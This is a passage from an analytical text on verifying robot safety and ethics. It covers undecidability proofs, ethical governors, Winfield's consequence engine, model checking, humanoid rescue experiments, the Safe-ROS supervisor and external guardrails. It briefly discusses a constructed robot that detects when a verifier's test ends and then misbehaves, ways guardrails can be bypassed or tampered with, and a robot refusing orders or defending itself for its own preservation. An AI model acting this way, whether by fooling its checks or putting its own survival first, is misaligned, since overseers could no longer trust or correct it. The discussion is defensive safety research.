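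The installer, or the robot itself, checks that the certificate is genuine and that its conditions are met. The assessor's judgement and the completeness of the conditions must still be taken on trust. A certificate for Robert's first module could have said that the robot must not attack sparkbots in custody unless another module announces each capture 0.8 seconds ahead, but only if the assessor had thought of prisoners. An assessor who has examined many modules is more likely to think of them than a developer writing a contract for their own module.

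### Why no checker works for every robot

Each of these methods fails for some modules. According to *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021), no general method could avoid this. The paper considers an observer who, unlike an installer with a black box, can read a robot's whole program and follow its internal state while it runs. Even this observer cannot tell correctly for every robot whether it will always obey a given set of legal or ethical rules.

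The result concerns non-trivial properties, such as obeying the law, which a robot can satisfy or violate depending on its program. The checker must answer yes or no for every robot in finite time.

The first proof uses the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Take any program $Q$ and build a robot that behaves lawfully and also runs 100 more steps of $Q$ each time it goes through its cycle of sensing, planning and acting. If $Q$ ever finishes, the robot switches to unlawful behaviour. So

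$$\text{the robot always obeys the law} \iff Q \text{ never finishes}$$

A program that could judge every robot could therefore judge every $Q$, which Turing showed is impossible. The robot runs only 100 steps at a time so that it always reacts promptly, as a real robot must.

This proof requires robots with unlimited memory, because $Q$ may need any amount. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann give a second proof for robots with limited memory, in which a robot uses the checker and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Suppose robot A is about to advise robot B, which faces a dilemma with two options. The observer considers it ethical to say "go left" and unethical to say "go right". A's program uses the checker to test whether a robot with B's program would give ethical advice in A's place. If the result is yes, A says "go right"; if no, A says "go left".

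Now let B have the same program as A. The checker's answer about B is then also its verdict on A, and A makes that verdict wrong whichever it is. The argument requires that the advice in such situations depend only on the data about B, so that the verdict applies to any robot with that program. A must also be able to run or call the checker. The argument doesn't involve the halting problem, so it rules out even a checker that is not a computer program, as long as robots can consult it.

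Rice's theorem is a similar result for ordinary programs. It states that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute. The theorem doesn't apply directly to robots, because it concerns programs that take an input and may eventually finish with a result, while a robot keeps exchanging messages with its environment and has to respond to each within a limited time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) prove a version for robots in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*.

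The proof combines a robot with a period of doing nothing. For a safety property such as "never attacks anyone", which an idle robot satisfies, the proof takes a robot that violates the property and delays its start until the program $Q$ finishes. For a liveness property such as "returns to its charger again and again", which an idle robot violates, it takes a robot that satisfies the property and makes it go idle when $Q$ finishes. In both cases the resulting robot violates the property exactly when $Q$ finishes, so deciding the property would solve the halting problem. The property has to meet some mild conditions, which exclude a few simple cases. One is "returns to its charger at least once", because a robot that goes idle after its first visit has already satisfied it.

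The same paper considers a verifier who also tests the robot interactively, choosing its inputs. Unlike the diesel cars, which could only infer from driving conditions that a test was under way, the constructed robot can detect when the verifier has stopped and what the verdict was. It starts to misbehave if the verdict is "yes" and behaves well for ever if it is "no".

### Robots built to be checked

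The impossibility results apply to checkers that must judge every possible robot, so they do not rule out a proof about a particular one. The gripper module with the 20-newton limit has a very short proof, although no checker can decide the same property for all gripper modules. The robots in the impossibility proofs are undecidable because someone deliberately added a feature such as an arbitrary program that runs in the background or a call to the checker itself. An installer can refuse modules that contain such features.

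The theorems also depend on requiring a definite yes or no about whether a module is safe. Proof-carrying code does not have to meet this requirement. Its checker accepts a module that comes with a valid proof and rejects any other, even if the module is safe. If the checker is correct, it never accepts a module that violates the policy. The theorems do not rule out such a checker, because it wrongly rejects some good modules. Wrongly rejecting a module is usually safer than wrongly accepting one, though it can be expensive for suppliers whose modules are good but hard to prove safe.

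Limited memory helps in principle. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that the question is decidable when finite-state machines describe both the robot's behaviour and the property. The proof for robots with limited memory assumes that they can consult the checker, so it does not rule out a checker that needs a data centre no robot can reach. In practice, most software has too many states to search them all. One kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits. An exhaustive search is therefore practical only when designers keep the number of relevant states small.

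Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting the programs that robots may run, and in their later paper they call for methods that make a system correct by construction. This conclusion seems right. But they go too far when they claim in the later paper that their results rule out ethical governors, which are programs that keep a robot from acting unethically while it runs. A governor that blocks unsafe commands has to check each command on one robot, and doesn't have to predict everything that any robot will ever do.

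Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide if an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral, so each trait needs its own analysis. He disputes an earlier paper on whether people could contain a highly intelligent machine. This dispute matters less to installers, because they choose which machines to consider and never have to judge arbitrary ones.

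A practical rule would be to make suppliers responsible for the evidence. Motherboard's *Does the Halting Problem Mean No Moral Robots*, a press account of an earlier argument from the halting problem, singles out one worthwhile recommendation, that whoever develops a moral machine should have to provide a way to verify it. Proof-carrying code and zero-knowledge proofs both work this way. The supplier knows why the module is safe, if it is, and can design it so that its safety is easy to prove.

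Such a rule would exclude many learned modules, because their suppliers often don't know why the modules work and could offer little more than test results. An owner who still wants a learned planner can look for requirements that don't depend on the planner, such as the 20-newton limit, which the gripper module enforces by itself.

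## Separate modules that check the robot's actions

Designers can apply the idea behind the gripper module's force limit to the whole robot by putting one small module between the unverified modules and the motors. This module blocks or replaces commands that break its rules. The planner can then be a neural network or a download from an app store, because the verifier only has to examine the small module and make sure that every command to the motors passes through it.

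Using a separate module to check actions is easiest when the rule is simple. Checking a force against a limit takes one comparison, but an ethical layer has to predict how an action will affect people, which requires more software and more information about the surroundings.

### Arkin's governor and Winfield's consequence engine

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the earliest practical proposal for an ethical governor in 2009 but did not test it on real robots, according to *Machine Ethics* by Winfield, Michael and colleagues. His governor checks a plan before the robot carries it out and blocks it if it violates an ethical constraint. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, describes two additions. Operators can override the governor by entering their credentials, which the robot stores for later review. The robot also keeps a "guilt" counter, which rises when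 the robot learns that it has acted unethically and makes it more cautious from then on. The override helps when the governor wrongly blocks an urgent action, but it also lets anyone with valid credentials remove the restraint.

A governor that can only prohibit plans cannot make the robot help anyone. If a person is walking towards a hole, a robot that stands still breaks no prohibition. In 2014, Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built a layer that could also choose to intervene, which they called a consequence engine. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe its steps:

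1. The robot's controller lists the actions it could take next.
2. The engine simulates each action, using an internal model of the robot, the people nearby and the surroundings.
3. It scores each predicted outcome for the robot and for the human: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole.
4. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine passes on the safe actions. Otherwise it passes on the actions with the least bad outcome for the human.

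Suppose a human is heading for the hole and the robot has three options.

| Action | Score for the human | Score for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on to the goal | 10 | 0 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Block the human's path | 4 | 4 |

The robot normally avoids collisions, but here the engine forwards only the third action, because a collision harms the human less than a fall.

The group tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One e-puck tried to reach a target without falling into a hole, while others stood in for humans and moved towards the hole. The stand-ins had their own collision avoidance, so the first robot could divert them by getting in their way. It never fell in, and it diverted a single human every time. With two humans, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Noise and the starting conditions affected which human moved first and whether the robot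 had time to reach both. Even so, a robot that always saves a lone person should ideally save at least one of two.

Applied literally, the if-then rule in step 4 can allow an action that wrecks the robot. Suppose nobody is near the hole, but someone is standing beside the robot. Driving to the goal scores 0 for both, driving into the hole scores 0 for the human and 10 for the robot, and turning into the person scores 4 for both. The human is not equally safe in all three cases, so the engine allows every action that scores 0 for the human, including driving into the hole. The e-pucks avoided this problem because their software combined the considerations in a weighted sum.

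### Model checking the consequence engine

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in a form that a model checker could verify. Their version ranks the types of individual it protects, here humans first and robots second. Let $H(a)$ be the total score for humans if the robot takes action $a$, and $R(a)$ the total for robots. From the available actions $A$, the engine selects

$$A_1 = \{a \in A : H(a)\ \text{is lowest}\} \qquad A_2 = \{a \in A_1 : R(a)\ \text{is lowest}\}$$

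and passes on $A_2$. This closes the gap. With the bystander beside the robot, $A_1$ contains driving to the goal and driving into the hole, and $A_2$ contains only driving to the goal.

The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), explores every possible execution of a Java program. It needs no separate model of the program, but the robot's surroundings must also be a Java program with a finite number of states. Dennis and colleagues therefore replaced the physical arena with a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each of two humans has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

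AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that the humans stay out of the hole, because in several situations the hole lies between the robot and a human, and the robot moves only in straight lines. Dennis and colleagues then proved the weaker property that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

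They proved this for both humans, which is surprising, since a robot would have to abandon one of two people who needed rescuing at once. The proof succeeded because of an accident of the set-up. The robot always started by moving to the far corner, so whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked its path to the second one, and the property doesn't apply to a human whom the robot cannot reach safely.

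PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, showed that in the grid the first human never falls in and the second falls in with a probability of 0.71875. The simulated robot therefore saves at least one human in every run and both in 28%, while the e-pucks saved at least one in 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can reach any square in a single step.

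They also verified the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. This gives 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 in total. In every case, if the engine selected an action that put the human in the hole, all the other actions did so too. If it selected one that put the robot in the hole, every other action either did the same or harmed the human.

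### Two humanoids and Asimov's laws

Later experiments used the Nao, the humanoid that played Robert. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) divide the ethical layer into modules that generate alternatives, predict their outcomes and evaluate them. They argue that a separate layer is easier to standardise across robots, and that owners can replace it when the robot's job changes.

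A red Nao played the human and a blue one carried the layer, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with two tables. The experimenters declared one of the tables dangerous. About once a second, the layer inferred from the red robot's gaze which table it was heading for. It then considered five destinations for the blue robot, namely the two tables and three points on the red robot's expected path. For each destination, it predicted how far each robot would end up from the danger, $d$ metres, and converted this into a score:

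$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

The score is 0.08 at the dangerous table and 0.92 half a metre away. The layer added the blue robot's score to the human's only if the human was safe and had given no order. If the scores of the best and worst destinations differed by more than 0.2, the layer sent the robot to the best one.

Vanderelst and Winfield used the same program in four experiments and changed only the goals, the human's order and which table was dangerous. In the first, the robot's goal was the dangerous table, and the layer sent it to the safe one. In the second, the human ordered the robot to the dangerous table, and it went. The layer did not intervene because the human was standing still and was equally safe either way, so the scores did not differ. In the third, the human walked towards danger and the robot intercepted the human, coming closer to the danger than the human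 did. In the fourth, the robot stopped carrying out an order to make the same rescue, then completed the order.

Two of the published figures are inconsistent. The layer generated interception points only if the human was moving at 0.05 metres per second or faster, but the human's top speed was about 0.03. With these values the layer should never have intercepted anyone, but it did, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

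In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues replaced the combined score with explicit comparisons, which are easier for people to follow and for a model checker to handle. Their layer first compares how far two tasks keep the human from danger. If both keep the human far enough away, it compares how well they carry out the human's order, and then how far they keep the robot from danger. A planner adds interception points only if all the tasks from the ordinary controller endanger the human. A recorder stores the data and reasoning behind each choice so investigators can reconstruct it after an accident.

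The thresholds for "far enough" strongly affect what the robot does. In one trial, two of the five possible destinations kept the human at least 1.5 metres from danger, and the layer chose the one that was safer for the robot. Because the simulation had misjudged the walking times, the robot reached the human from the side instead of waiting on the human's path. In another trial, Bremner and colleagues lowered the human's threshold to 1 metre and added a rule favouring longer waiting times. The robot then waited on the path, which made the interception more reliable but let the human come closer to the danger. They report one trial, described as representative of several, for each of five demonstrations, so the results show that the layer can work but not how often it does.

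### The cost of comparing three tasks

Bremner and colleagues used AJPF to prove three properties that correspond to Asimov's laws. The first is that the layer never selects a task that leaves the human in significantly more danger than an alternative would. They translated the layer's Python rules into Java automatically, so the verified rules are closer to the ones on the robot than a version rewritten by hand would be.

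| Tasks to compare | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, with any comparison results | not known | stopped after a week |
| Three, with consistent comparison results | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

"Consistent" means, among other things, that if the first task is better than the second and the second is better than the third, then the first is better than the third. Without this assumption, the third task could be better than the first, and the layer would select none of them because each is worse than another. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that the real comparisons are consistent, and suggest that a runtime monitor could check such assumptions on the working robot.

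They consider three tasks sufficient because the planner generates three. But the layer adds these to the controller's own tasks, and in their trials the robot chose among five. The properties probably also hold for five tasks, because they compare two tasks at a time and the program treats every pair alike, but the model checker did not verify this.

### The best option by the layer's own ranking

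These proofs show that the layer selects the option it ranks best. The outcome is ethical only if the list includes an acceptable option, the simulation predicts its effects correctly, and the ranking reflects what matters. Bremner and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can prove that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but one can prove that it acts for the right reasons, given its information.

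Their paper contains an error that such a proof would miss. The printed definition of the comparison has its inequalities the wrong way round, so the "better" of two dangerous tasks is the one that leaves the human closer to the danger. The trials indicate that the robot's program does not contain this mistake. But the model checker supplied every possible result of the comparisons as an input instead of calculating distances, so the three properties would also hold for a robot with the inequalities reversed.

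The scores can also lead to bad choices even when the program is correct. The engine of Dennis and colleagues adds up the scores of all the humans, because they wanted to minimise the number of people harmed. One person in the hole scores 10, while three people in collisions score 12 in total. The engine would therefore let one person fall into the hole to prevent three others from being bumped. The proof with four abstract actions did not reveal this, because each of those actions involved at most one human collision.

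Dennis and colleagues list other limits. The engine rates an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. It also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless action after which every possible action harms someone. And people have to set the priorities beforehand.

Claims about the robots' ethics should therefore be modest. Winfield and colleagues quote a moral philosopher who accepted that such a robot can take account of one kind of moral consideration, the consequences for people's safety, but not that it can choose the right action all things considered.

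### Dependence on correct perception

Briggs argues that a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner could still act wrongly, because it must first work out the morally relevant facts from what its sensors detect, and it may get them wrong.

He illustrates this with an imaginary robot that has one ethical rule, not to knock down a tower of drinks cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot refuses a direct order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. But when the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it drives into the cans, because it has no rule connecting driving forward with knocking things over. Briggs then adds the missing rule, and the operator says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. A robot that believes this drives into the tower again. A version that trusts its sensors over the operator still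 accepts the operator's claim that the owner has given the tower away. If the robot stops believing anyone who has ordered something unethical, honest users who mixed up the towers can no longer correct their mistake.

The Nao experiments left out most of this problem. Overhead cameras measured the positions of the robots and tables 30 times a second, using reflective markers, and the experimenters specified for the layer which table was dangerous. Bremner and colleagues also assumed that the human walks in a straight line to one of the objects in the arena. A care robot has no such help. Winfield and colleagues also point out that the risk depends on the person. A fall that a healthy adult would hardly notice may seriously injure someone frail.

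### Safe-ROS

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, gave the checking module a much simpler task. Their robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary ROS software navigates using methods that can occasionally produce unsafe movements, and a separate supervisor enforces a single requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

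One program reads the laser scanner and reports "too close" if the smallest distance in the scan is below 5 centimetres. The supervisor's only rule is to request a stop when it receives this report and record that the robot has stopped. A third program, the interceptor, normally forwards velocity commands from the navigation software to the motors unchanged, but after a stop request it replaces them with zero.

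Benjumea and colleagues verified the supervisor and the interceptor separately. For the supervisor, AJPF proved

$$G(\text{too close} \rightarrow F\ \text{stopped})$$

where $F$ means "eventually". The requirement says "immediately", but AJPF cannot express deadlines. A robot that stopped after hitting the obstacle would satisfy the formula. "Too close" and "stopped" are also beliefs of the supervisor, which records "stopped" itself as soon as it has sent the request. The formula would therefore hold even if the wheels kept turning.

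The proof may also be weak because the code that Benjumea and colleagues print for the simulated surroundings supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close". Unless other code supplies that belief, the supervisor never has to react to an obstacle during the verification, and the formula is trivially true.

A Dafny model of the interceptor has been proved to send only zero velocities while a stop request is in force and to forward commands unchanged otherwise. The program on the robot is written in Python, so someone has to check that it matches the model. The model starts in the forwarding state, and on the robot, normal driving resumes when no new stop requests arrive. If the supervisor crashes or loses its connection, the interceptor therefore receives no requests and lets every command through. Designers can avoid this by requiring a regular "all clear" message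 and stopping the robot when it doesn't arrive.

In simulation, the robot visited three inspection points and returned to its start. The supervisor stopped the robot so often that Benjumea and colleagues had to adjust the navigation software, and the supervisor still intervened several times after that. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time. They do not report how many trials they ran, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

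Speed matters too. Suppose 0.1 seconds pass between the measurement and the start of braking, and the robot then slows down by 1 metre per second every second. At a speed $v$, it needs

$$0.1\,v + \frac{v^2}{2}$$

metres to stop. This stays below 5 centimetres only up to about 0.23 metres per second. A faster robot would hit the obstacle even if the supervisor worked perfectly.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the supervisor's decisions, but not errors in perception, delayed messages or inaccurate motors. They also note that the prototype's supervisor shares a laser scanner and a computer with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both. They say they have not formally established that the whole system is safe, which would require showing how its safety follows from the interaction of the two parts.

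### Guardrails that nothing can bypass

Kim and colleagues want the protection for robots with foundation models to be outside the model, and they insist that no plan or command may bypass it. They don't think it is enough to build safety into the model, as some researchers prefer, for example by training it on human feedback or written principles. One reason is that the robot will meet situations unlike its training data. Another is that catastrophic failures are rare in that data, so the model learns least about the most important cases. Attackers can also use manipulated instructions or images to get past safeguards inside the model.

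They add that a guardrail should not share parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and should share as little training data as possible. This is convincing and fairly easy to achieve for physical limits, since a force limit does not depend on the planner's training. It is harder for judgements about context, such as whether to hand someone a knife, because the guardrail then probably needs its own foundation model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies often share training data and may therefore make the same mistakes.

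Errors shared by the planner and the guardrail can make the robot much less safe. Suppose the planner proposes something dangerous in one of 1,000 tasks, and the guardrail misses one in 100 dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If half of the planner's errors come from a misunderstanding that the guardrail shares, one gets through about once in 2,000 tasks.

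Kim and colleagues present an argument and a design but no measurements. They call for tests that include rare but catastrophic situations. Such tests would also have to compare modular guardrails with well-trained models, because listing the weaknesses of the alternatives does not show that modular guardrails are "necessary". The Safe-ROS trials support the narrower claim that an external module can stop a robot whose navigation software makes mistakes.

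A new module that publishes directly to the motors would bypass a guardrail, so the integrator has to prevent this, for instance by putting the guardrail in the operating system, as with the ethical substrate. Another risk, listed by Winfield and colleagues, is that someone could tamper with an ethical machine to make it unethical. In a separate paper, Vanderelst and Winfield found that the same components could be used for harm.

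### Permitting self-defence

The ethical layers tested on the Naos rank the robot's own safety last, so one order is enough to send the robot to the dangerous table. Winfield and colleagues mention a robot by Briggs and Matthias Scheutz that declines an instruction if it reasons that obeying would harm itself. Self-defence, unlike refusing an order, may hurt someone.

Suppose a human attacks a robot that uses Dennis and colleagues' engine. Standing still scores 0 for the human and 10 for the robot, and pushing the attacker away scores 4 for the human and 0 for the robot. The engine compares the humans' scores first, so the robot stands still and lets the attacker destroy it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a robot might reasonably move too close to a person to prevent its own destruction, but they recognise that their engine cannot express such an exception.

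A designer can partly solve this problem by dividing individuals into more types in the ranked list. The engine could rank bystanders and prisoners first, the robot second and attackers last. The robot could then push an attacker away if this harmed no bystanders or prisoners.

This ranking would also protect Robert's prisoner. A sparkbot counts as an attacker while at large and as a prisoner once in custody. When the self-defence module proposes to attack the prisoner, the engine predicts harm to an individual in the ranking's first group and rejects the attack in favour of continuing to hold the prisoner. This works even if nobody has found the faulty rule in the self-defence module, as long as all the module's commands pass through the engine.

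The prisoner's safety then depends on the robot labelling the prisoner correctly. If the robot mistakes a bystander for an attacker, or the report of a capture arrives late, the engine ranks the victim last. The engine still chooses the action it scores highest, so a proof about the engine remains valid even when the robot harms the wrong individual. Anyone designing a layer that permits self-defence therefore needs evidence of how reliably the robot recognises attackers, which is much harder to obtain than a proof about the ranking.

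Like any fixed priority, this ranking doesn't account for how severe each harm is. With attackers ranked last, the engine would allow any injury to an attacker to prevent a scratch on the robot, unless the designer added a separate limit on force.

A supervisor like the one in Safe-ROS avoids these judgements, but it would make self-defence almost impossible because it would freeze Robert as soon as an attacker came within 5 centimetres.

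### When stopping is unsafe

Benjumea and colleagues warn that stopping a robot is not always safe, particularly near a hazard, although many safety modules treat it as the safe response to any problem. An inspection robot that stops beside a strong source of radiation may fail there, and people would then have to go in to retrieve it.

Kim and colleagues describe a household robot that is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A module with the rule "no hot objects near a child" would reject the plan and leave the robot standing there holding the pan. In their design, the monitoring layer sets a minimum distance that the motor filter can enforce, for example 1 metre for a hot object and 0.3 metres for an ordinary one. If the filter can keep that distance, the robot slows down, goes around the child and puts the pan down farther away. The planning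 gate rejects the plan only if the filter cannot.

The consequence engine also has no fixed safe response. It can simulate standing still like any other action and reject it if someone would be harmed. But a module that compares several actions needs a correct prediction for each, and predicting takes time. Kim and colleagues suggest that the motor filter make cautious adjustments until the planning gate has reached a decision.

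Benjumea and colleagues concede that a hardware switch could enforce their supervisor's present rule, which only stops the robot. They plan a version that drives the robot back to a door along stored waypoints. This version would need the robot's position and a clear path to the door, so its proof would have to include assumptions about localisation and obstacles that the stopping rule does not need.
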